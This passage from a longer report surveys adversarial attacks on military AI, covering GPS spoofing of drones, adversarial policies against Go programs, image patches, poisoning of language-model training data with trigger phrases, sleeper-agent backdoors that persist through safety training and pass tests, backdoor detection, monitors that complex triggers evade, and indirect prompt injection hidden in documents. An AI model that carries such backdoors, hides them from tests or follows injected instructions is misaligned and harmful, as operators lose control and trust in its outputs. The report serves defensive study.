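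An attacker can spoof satellite navigation by transmitting false positioning signals, without access to the drone's computer. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) simulates an attacker who keeps the errors small to avoid triggering the drone's integrity checks. Drones may then complete their missions but take worse routes and misjudge their distance from obstacles, so a test that counted only completed missions would miss most of the damage. The developers trained their policy on errors calculated from gradients, then tested it on spoofing, which is a different kind of attack. The policy still navigated efficiently, which is better evidence of robustness than a test on the attack used in training.

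*ASGARD* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a drone's control commands. A simulated drone running the paper's protective software completed an average of 95% of missions when the attacker interfered with one channel, such as pitch or thrust. When the attacker interfered with every channel, the drone completed 67% and crashed in 10%. However, an attacker who can rewrite a drone's commands has already broken into it and could probably bring it down without subtle manipulation.

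### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, an attacker needs no special access during play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using only legal moves. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. They trained an opponent only on its own moves from thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

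The researchers' first opponent led KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. The opponent won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was undecided, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

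They repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious flaw. The new opponent draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The opponent won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture. Amateurs can beat this opponent, which plays Go badly and wins only because it has learned where KataGo fails.

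KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of training games from ring positions. The original attack then won none of 50 games against one retrained version. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. A later KataGo, trained on many more ring positions, lost 56% of games to a new variant of the attack even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. They then trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. It resisted the attacks it had met, but a new attacker that used less than 5% as much computing won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. The same attacker won only 4% when the program examined 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. Finally, they replaced KataGo's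 convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and the new program lost 78% of games to an adapted attack.

High average skill therefore says little about how a system will perform in the worst case. Robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go, since the rules are fixed, the attacker has few options and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. A defender on a battlefield lacks the first two advantages and may lack the third.

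The Go experiments also tested whether an attack works on an unfamiliar system. Without further training, the ring attack won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the recorded games and won over 90% of games against a KataGo program run by someone else. Other players have used it against several leading programs. An attack that people can understand and adapt may be more useful to an army than a computer-generated one that works only on the model it was designed for.

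### Adversarial training and its cost

KataGo's ring positions were a mild form of adversarial training. For image models, developers run PGD on each picture in a labelled batch to find the change, within a set limit, that most misleads the current model. They then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, using the correct labels. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so they must run the search again for the next batch.

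*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four recent models trained in this way on ImageNet, with three PGD steps per picture and a limit of 4/255 (about 1.6%) of the brightness range. Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so three steps roughly quadruple the computing needed for training.

The loss of accuracy in robust models has been hard to see because researchers usually compare these models with one another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models, using RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each model with the same four attacks. The 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design, and 46.7% under attack. The gap on unaltered pictures averaged 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny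 pictures in ten categories, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories (14.0 points for models with an exact counterpart). The most robust ImageNet model scored 78.8% on unaltered pictures and 62.1% on attacked ones. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so current methods may lose somewhat less accuracy.

Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, derive a rule for deciding. If an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacked and all errors are equally harmful, robustness is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs attacked, the loss must be less than 0.95 percentage points.

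Their rule assumes that a robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones, which the ImageNet results contradict. If we use Bunzel's averages instead, and assume that an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, the two kinds of model make equally many errors when about 15% of pictures are attacks. If an error on an attacked picture is ten times as bad as any other, the break-even point falls to just under 2%. A vehicle detector might see far fewer attacks than that on a normal flight, but the enemy would put its patches on the vehicles it most wanted to protect. Errors on ordinary pictures can also be very serious, as when the detector labels a bus as a troop carrier.

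Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. Wang, Lau and colleagues tried it on their few hundred street pictures and found it unstable and ineffective. They instead blacked out the background in some of the training pictures and pasted patches of random noise onto the cars, so that the model had to rely on the visible parts of the car. With this training, the average score on unpatched cars fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. On patched cars, the defended model scored 0.73 when the patch was designed for the original model and 0.62 when it was designed for the defended one. The method may suit armed forces, which often have few labelled pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles.

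### Filters, detectors and ensembles

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides most defences into three groups. Developers can train the model on attacked pictures, clean each picture before the model receives it, or add a second program that rejects inputs showing signs of an attack.

JPEG compression is a simple way to clean a picture because it discards fine detail, including many faint adversarial patterns. In the side-street tests it worked well against patches of random noise but gave almost no protection against the adversarial patch, which the attacker had made smooth so that it would survive printing and low resolution. Another defence, PAD, is meant to find patches and cover them. In one picture it found only one of two, and the detector missed the car even after PAD had covered its patch. None of the added defences that Wang, Lau and colleagues compared with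 their own raised the average score above 0.48. The test was also an easy one for these defences, because the attacker had designed the patches to fool plain detectors, not to get past compression or covering.

A detector can be very accurate against the attack it was designed to catch. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) presents an attack using near-infrared light that existing defences failed to stop, along with a detector for it. The detector scored up to 99% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. But an attacker who knows about a detector can try to mislead it as well. One method alters the input until the model's internal representation of it matches that of a genuine picture from another category. A detector that inspects that representation then has little to find.

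An ensemble combines the answers of several models, in the hope that an attacker cannot mislead them all at once. But the attacker can search for one change that raises their combined loss, which is easier because attacks that work on one model tend to work on others. Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated were ensembles. The Go experiments suggest the same problem, since several programs with the ring flaw would probably still lose the ring if they voted on moves.

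### Why published defences fail

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018) identified one common reason why defences that stop known attacks fail against new ones. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Harmful inputs still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues circumvented all seven defences, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

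The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways a defence can hide the gradient. It can include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness so that the gradient changes each time, or run the input through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. To get around a cleaning step with no gradient, attackers run the real step when calculating the model's answer but treat it as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. To get around randomness, they average the gradient over many runs.

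Researchers then drew up five warning signs of a hidden gradient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that others had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness, although some defences hide the gradient without showing them.

A fair test requires an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Almost no developers ran such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated came from this later period, and almost all had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Often the developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Existing techniques were enough to defeat all thirteen, but no single method worked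 on every one.

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that an attack on a published defence took two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final break, and that this is typical.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench tests this claim by giving language-model agents the paper and code for a defence and asking them to break it. One agent broke 75% of simplified defences written for teaching but only 13% of those from real research code. The best agent on the real code broke 21%. The experiments used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have far surpassed, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now. If agents become good at breaking defences, a defender could test a model much more thoroughly before deployment, but an enemy who obtained the model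 could use the same agents to attack it.

### A score depends on the testers

A reported defence score shows only the minimum rate at which a model can be misled. The most robust ImageNet model classifies 62% of attacked pictures correctly, so a capable attacker working within the same limits can mislead it on at least 38%. A better attack could raise that figure, and further failed attacks would not lower it. Only a certificate can set a maximum, and it covers only small changes.

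A model's measured accuracy also depends on how testers combine the results of different attacks. If three attacks each mislead a model on a different 20% of pictures, reporting only the strongest attack gives an accuracy of 80%, but an attacker who can choose the best attack for each picture reduces accuracy to 40%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack on each picture.

Wang, Lau and colleagues show how much a small extra effort can change the result. Their defended detector had an average score of 0.62 under the main attack designed with knowledge of the defence. When they started that attack's search from a random pattern, instead of the patch that had worked on the undefended model, the score fell to 0.48, just below the usual threshold for a detection. They did not run a defence-aware version of another attack, which places patches around the car, because it would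 have taken over 600 times as much computation. An enemy state that had the model could supply that much computation.

A real enemy may well not have the model, so an experiment that assumes access can overstate what that enemy could do, even if it also understates the worst case. Most of these tests use public pictures, and some give the attacker the defender's own training data. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), which studies systems that recognise drones by their radio signals, is stricter: it trains the attacker's substitute models on different recordings from those used to train the target. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has also varied the attacker's knowledge in steps. Digital tests usually insert the altered pixels directly into the model's input, so they don't show whether the pattern would still work despite the effects of paint,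 mud, distance or a cheap lens.

In these experiments, the side under attack seldom reacts. A frozen copy of KataGo keeps losing in the same way, whereas an army might retrain its detector, add a sensor or send someone to look. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should prefer such changes to the surrounding system over robust models, because attacks are rare and other protections often cost less. Their argument applies only partly to war, because a capable enemy has a strong motive to attack.

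Tseng and colleagues came closest to staging a contest in which both sides adapt. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, and stopping any one known attack took little computing. But the attackers eventually won because they could keep practising against each new version of the program. In war, an enemy might lose that access with every software update, and the defender might not recognise the attacks it needs to learn from.

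## Laboratory experiments on poisoned data and language models

Poisoning the training data builds a weakness into a model during training. An attacker who instead misleads a finished model may have to start again whenever the defender updates it. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic-sign model with a backdoor. The model learns from a few mislabelled pictures to classify any stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign.

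Large language models are open to the same attack. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, using a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can publish a web page that ends up in the pretraining text, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that poisoning a later stage requires access that ordinary web users do not have.

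### A trigger planted with 250 documents

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including variations in the amount of clean text and three repeats of each run.

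Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the connection would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers chose this effect because it does little harm and they could measure it straight after pretraining. They measured it using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 means the output has clearly deteriorated.

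With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, while their output without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

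Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Triggered compliance with harmful requests is closer to what an enemy would want, but the enemy would have to get access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor that supplies it.

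Making a model produce gibberish is of little use to an enemy because an operator would notice it immediately. A model that left one brigade out of its summaries would be more useful, but these experiments do not show how many documents that would take. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Publishing 250 pages is easy, and propaganda operations such as the pro-Russian Pravda network publish far more, but developers decide which pages to include in the training data.

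### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a usable product. When they continued training on clean text, the German trigger gradually became less reliable, and the rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes pretraining attacks that poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data and survived fine-tuning. For the 13-billion-parameter model, even the lower rate would mean about 15,000 documents, roughly 60 times as many as Souly and colleagues used.

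Safety training has a poor record of removing backdoors deliberately trained into a model. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared. The behaviour persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. The behaviour probably persisted because training changes how a model responds mostly to inputs like those in the training examples, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot include it.

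According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a specialised form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal signals, rather than its input text, improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. A buyer could reasonably use it as a precaution, but it would not prove that the model had no backdoor.

### Searching for hidden triggers

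The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA wanted software that could detect backdoors, which it called "Trojans", in a model before anyone deployed it. The programme began work in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. Testers trained clean and backdoored models, research teams submitted detectors, and the testers ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen.

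The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that reliably forces one answer. It needs much more computing and assumes the trigger is small and consistent, but it was arguably the more successful method.

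The testers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. A Purdue University team using trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021. It scored 0.96 and 0.93 in two later rounds on object detectors. In 2024, four teams scored 1.0 on language models.

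The perfect scores came from an easy test, because every trigger in those backdoored language models worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The effect was much smaller in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Unreliable triggers can still help an enemy who gets several chances. If a trigger works 30% of the time and ten drones with the same flawed model each pass it once, it has a 97% chance of fooling at least one of them, provided the drones' errors are independent.

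False alarms are another problem. A clean model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. These flaws, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans", often set off the detectors. Suppose that one in 100 models offered to an armed force has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags nine backdoored ones and 99 clean ones. The buyer has to investigate or reject all 108, although a flagged clean model may still have a weakness worth fixing.

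Detectors also tended to be specific to the round for which their developers had tuned them. They worked fairly well across different model designs but were very sensitive to details of training, such as how fast the model learned. The programme did not cover reasoning models, AI agents (models that take actions through other software) or language models with more than seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is unworkable for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers are subtler and can be abstract ideas rather than fixed phrases.

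TrojAI measured backdoor removal with a score called fidelity, which multiplies the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of ordinary accuracy the model keeps. A treatment that cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One of the best methods corrected the internal signals of sign-reading models as they ran. It cut the trigger's success to 7% with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas simple pruning left it at 24% and reduced accuracy much more. But the method had learned from 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and a buyer would rarely have such a collection. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved.

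Newer scanners try to recover poisoned training data from the language model itself. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" prompts a model to reproduce training examples that it has memorised, then looks for repeated phrases that might be triggers. On a task involving insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a poisoned model does reproduce its poisoned examples, using one whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This was a hard case because the scanner targets fixed phrases, but an enemy could deliberately choose a trigger of this kind.

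### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection without access to the model's training. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that deletes the user's messages because of text hidden in an online PDF it reads.

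Decision-support systems that read open sources are vulnerable because an enemy can write some of those sources. A headquarters might use a language model to summarise news sites, social media and captured documents. An instruction hidden in one of these sources could make the model leave out reports about a certain bridge, or rank a decoy as the most urgent target. If the system can also search files or send messages, the instruction might make it leak the headquarters' information. The attack can take effect as soon as the system reads the page, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a new model is trained on it.

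Researchers have published many defences, and most seemed effective until someone tested them with stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's safeguards. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually after testing them with a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences, one that marks the trusted text and another that repeats the user's request after the document, old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%.

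People were often the best attackers. Mathematical searches for harmful changes work very well on pictures but remain unreliable on language models, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues organised a competition with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario where the fixed list had failed.

By autumn 2026, some leading models resisted more than 99% of the attacks collected in a similar competition. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that shared notes on what worked. Each of their 100 scenarios gave a model a routine task and hid an instruction to do something unrelated but harmless, such as recording a blood-pressure reading. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

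| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

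Newer Gemini models resisted far better. The weaker attacker never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but a stronger attacker with more attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios, so a developer who had tested only with the weaker one would have missed the vulnerability. A military system that passes its tests could likewise become vulnerable when the enemy gets a better model, even if the system itself doesn't change.

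These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-protected product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters normally used with the Gemini models. In a separate test with those filters on, a weaker attacker with only 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. Models may also refuse an obviously harmful instruction more readily than a harmless one, but this would give a headquarters little protection, since leaving a bridge out of a summary doesn't look harmful either.

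Some developers try to limit the damage from an attack rather than make the model immune. They design the surrounding software so that text from an untrusted document cannot determine which actions the system takes. This can stop a hidden instruction from making the system send a file to the enemy. It helps less when the system only produces summaries, because a commander may still act on a false one.

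### Copying the target

An army would not allow hundreds of attempts on its headquarters software, but an attacker who has extracted a copy of the model can practise on the copy in private.

An attacker can copy the linear tank detector described earlier if it returns its score. The attacker sends one picture, then 10,000 versions of it, each with a different input made slightly brighter. Dividing the change in score by the change in brightness gives that input's weight exactly, so 10,001 queries reveal the whole model. In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so attackers usually train an approximate substitute on the target's answers.

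Attackers also benefit from partial leaks. When they could read the reasoning that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote before answering, its resistance fell from 73% to 61%. An army can hide that reasoning, limit the number of queries and keep its software off public networks. Those measures are much less useful if the system is built on a model whose parameters are public, because the enemy can download the same model. The army's fine-tuning changes the model, but Kurakin and colleagues report that some automated attacks transfer reasonably well between models.

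### Protecting the data supply

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first. The defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker may not have foreseen. In prompt injection, the attacker can instead study the defence before writing the malicious document.

Inspecting the data by hand would achieve little. If every document in the largest model's training text were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Automated filters can check every document and should easily find pages of gibberish, but poison that reads like ordinary prose is harder to filter out. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn a response to a secret prompt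 although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training text.

Provenance records show where each item came from and whether it has changed since. They help against an attacker who tampers with a page after someone has approved it, which *The 'Sure' Trap* describes as a practical attack on widely used web collections, but not if the page was already poisoned when it was approved or if the enemy staged what a drone filmed.

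Access control suits the later stages better than pretraining. An armed force can vet the people who label its pictures, restrict who can change the fine-tuning data and require a second person to approve changes. It has no such control over the pretraining of a model it buys. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it depends on. They recommend combining checks on sources with filters, ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring in use.

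Monitoring is meant to catch a backdoor as it activates, which may be easier than finding the trigger beforehand. In TrojAI's experiments, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal signals detected active backdoors with an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come later. These classifiers were trained on examples containing the trigger, which a real defender would not have. Other researchers have detected sleeper agents without such examples, with an AUC above 0.99. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that complex triggers were harder to detect for monitors that read internal signals. Its own method, which does not rely on patterns in those signals, also caught a backdoor designed to evade such monitors.

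Even a good monitor may have its first chance to detect a backdoor in the opening hours of a war, since an enemy has good reason to save the trigger until then and testers cannot try every possible phrase in advance. The force also needs a way to keep working after an alarm, such as analysts who can read the reports themselves. Otherwise, an enemy who learns what sets off the monitor could set it off deliberately to shut the system down.

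## Feasibility trials with vehicles, radar and speech

Most of the attacks described so far reached the model as computer files. On a battlefield, an attacker has to print or build something and put it in the right place, and its effect may not survive distance, weather or the enemy's sensor. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, examined how hard this would be and appears to be the most detailed public study of its kind.

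The researchers imagined a near-future force that uses AI to find a valuable asset the enemy wants to keep hidden. The AI analyzes data from cameras, synthetic aperture radar and receivers that intercept voice communications. The researchers excluded enemies who break into the force's network, because an intruder there could do far more damage than altering a few pixels. The attacks therefore had to work through physical objects or transmitted signals, although most of them were simulated.

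| Experiment | Physical or simulated | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | Simulated | 73% accuracy | 8% if the attacker knew the model fully, 18% if not at all |
| Patches added to aerial pictures | Simulated | Varied by detector | Average precision near zero |
| Patches on a Jeep filmed by a drone | Physical | Jeep located in most frames | Jeep located wrongly at about 100 feet, no effect higher up |
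| Radar reflectors on vehicles | Simulated | 57% mean average precision | 32%, or 56% after retraining |
| Speaker identification | Simulated | 82% accuracy | 70% with a sophisticated attack, 32% with a slowed recording |
| Voice clips sent by radio | Physical | Too noisy to transcribe | Too noisy to transcribe |

### What the attacker needs to know

The image classifier was a small network trained on the tiny images in CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to alter every pixel, and varied what the attacker knew. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy of the model, and to 10% when the attacker had the training data and the architecture but not the parameters. It fell to 16% with only the training data, 15% with only the architecture, and 18% with neither.

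Secrecy therefore protected this classifier very little, possibly because CIFAR-10 pictures are so uniform that any substitute model ends up close to the target. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. An enemy's pictures of tanks would probably differ from the defender's by much more than blur, so the 18% figure may well overstate the harm an uninformed enemy could do.

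Two defences had serious drawbacks. A force could split its training data into three, train a separate model on each part and switch to a spare if an enemy stole the one in use. But these models were weaker and scored only 10% to 12% under the uninformed attack, worse than the single model. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made attacks much less effective but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 20%.

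### A Jeep in the desert

For the physical trial, a drone photographer filmed a Jeep Wrangler driving around a desert property in California, from heights of up to 400 feet. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. The team fixed patches four feet square to the Jeep and laid others along its route, collecting 22 video sequences. They used three main detectors, which they had trained on satellite pictures, aerial pictures of cars, and drone pictures of a Humvee. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors.

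The patches worked well when the team added them digitally to existing pictures. Mean average precision, which averages a detector's precision over all the kinds of object it looks for, fell to 2% or less on every detector. The Humvee detector still located the Humvee but also reported many vehicles that were not there. Its precision fell from 71% to 2%, while its average recall, roughly the share of real vehicles found, fell only from 77% to 73%. The car detector missed almost all the cars, with recall falling from 62% to 1%. A patch of random colours reduced that detector's recall to 38%.

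In the desert, the results were much weaker. At about 100 feet, the patches made detectors mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. Hartnett and colleagues, however, say they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended, either by hiding the Jeep or by creating false vehicles. The two accounts are compatible if a badly drawn box counts as a disturbance but not as a success. The difference matters little to an enemy trying to hide, because two reported objects draw as much attention as one.

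The printed patches probably failed because they were too small. They did produce false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone, and a patch added digitally to the desert footage also worked. But the team had designed the smaller patches as squares 160 pixels wide. In the satellite pictures, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, that is 48 metres, about 40 times the width of the printed version. If a drone's camera showed five centimetres of ground per pixel, the printed patch would be only about 24 pixels wide. In one digital test, shrinking the patch or the picture by about a tenth was enough to make the attack fail.

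A more determined attacker might have done better. The team optimised none of its patches for different angles or lighting, and only one for different sizes, though that one did no better than the rest. The detectors were also modest for their time. Each took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor, and the satellite detector had a precision of 5%, against 28% for the winner of a public contest on the same pictures.

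Another trial suggests that 100 feet is not a general limit. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports physical results, credited to Du and colleagues (2022), for printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs. With the camera 40 metres (about 130 feet) above a side street, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its level without a patch. From a drone at 60 metres, it fell to between 21% and 75% of that level. These attackers also knew the detector, and the figures don't measure how often it missed the car.

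The same trial shows how digital tests can lead an attacker to choose the wrong method. In those tests, strips laid around the car reduced confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. In the street, the strips reduced confidence by only 25% to 57%, and the roof patch was the better choice. A likely reason is that a roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips change how they line up with it.

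Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant aircraft could require a patch at least as large as a football field, which would rule out moving vehicles. The exact size is doubtful, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels cover it, and a lens long enough to show a vehicle at that range would also magnify a patch on its roof. The desert trial does support the broader point that distance weakens a patch, since the detectors kept finding the Jeep after the pattern had become too small to affect them. The defender also chooses the height, angle and lens, and can run each picture through the detector at several sizes to defeat a patch designed for one of them.

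### One frame in a hundred

According to Zhang and colleagues, even a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle, because the detector would still identify it once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a patch that fails in one frame out of 100 fails every 3.3 seconds on average. Its chance of hiding the vehicle for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

According to a note to the study, this assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the patch instead either works or fails for a whole ten-second view, and fails in one view out of 100, the average wait for a detection is about 17 minutes.

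This does not simply favour the enemy, because a single detection is easy to mistake for a false alarm. If a tracking program needs three detections in a row, independent failures would produce them only about once every nine hours. A ten-second failure would give it 300 consecutive frames, enough to confirm the vehicle and follow it. The figure of 3.3 seconds is therefore correct under its assumption, but it is a poor guide to how long a vehicle could avoid being tracked. No patch in the desert came close to 99% success.

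### Reflectors on a radar picture

Radar images are hard for people to read, so reading them is an attractive use of AI. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in public radar images that had been pasted onto larger scenes. They then calculated the echo from a one-foot-wide corner reflector and added it to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect.

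After retraining on pictures with reflectors, the detector recovered to 56%. This is good evidence that a defender can adapt to one known trick, but weaker evidence about reflectors in general, because the retrained detector was tested on the same centred reflectors as before. An enemy could move them, add more or use larger ones, and the researchers expected that large enough reflectors would hide a scene completely.

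An enemy also has reasons not to try to fool only the AI. Reflectors show up as bright spots, which usually indicate something man-made, so they might prompt the other side to send a camera or ask an analyst to look. Transmitters that add noise or false objects to a radar picture require precise tracking of the radar, but they can deceive people as well as software, so an enemy that can use them gains nothing by fooling only the AI.

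### Disguising a voice

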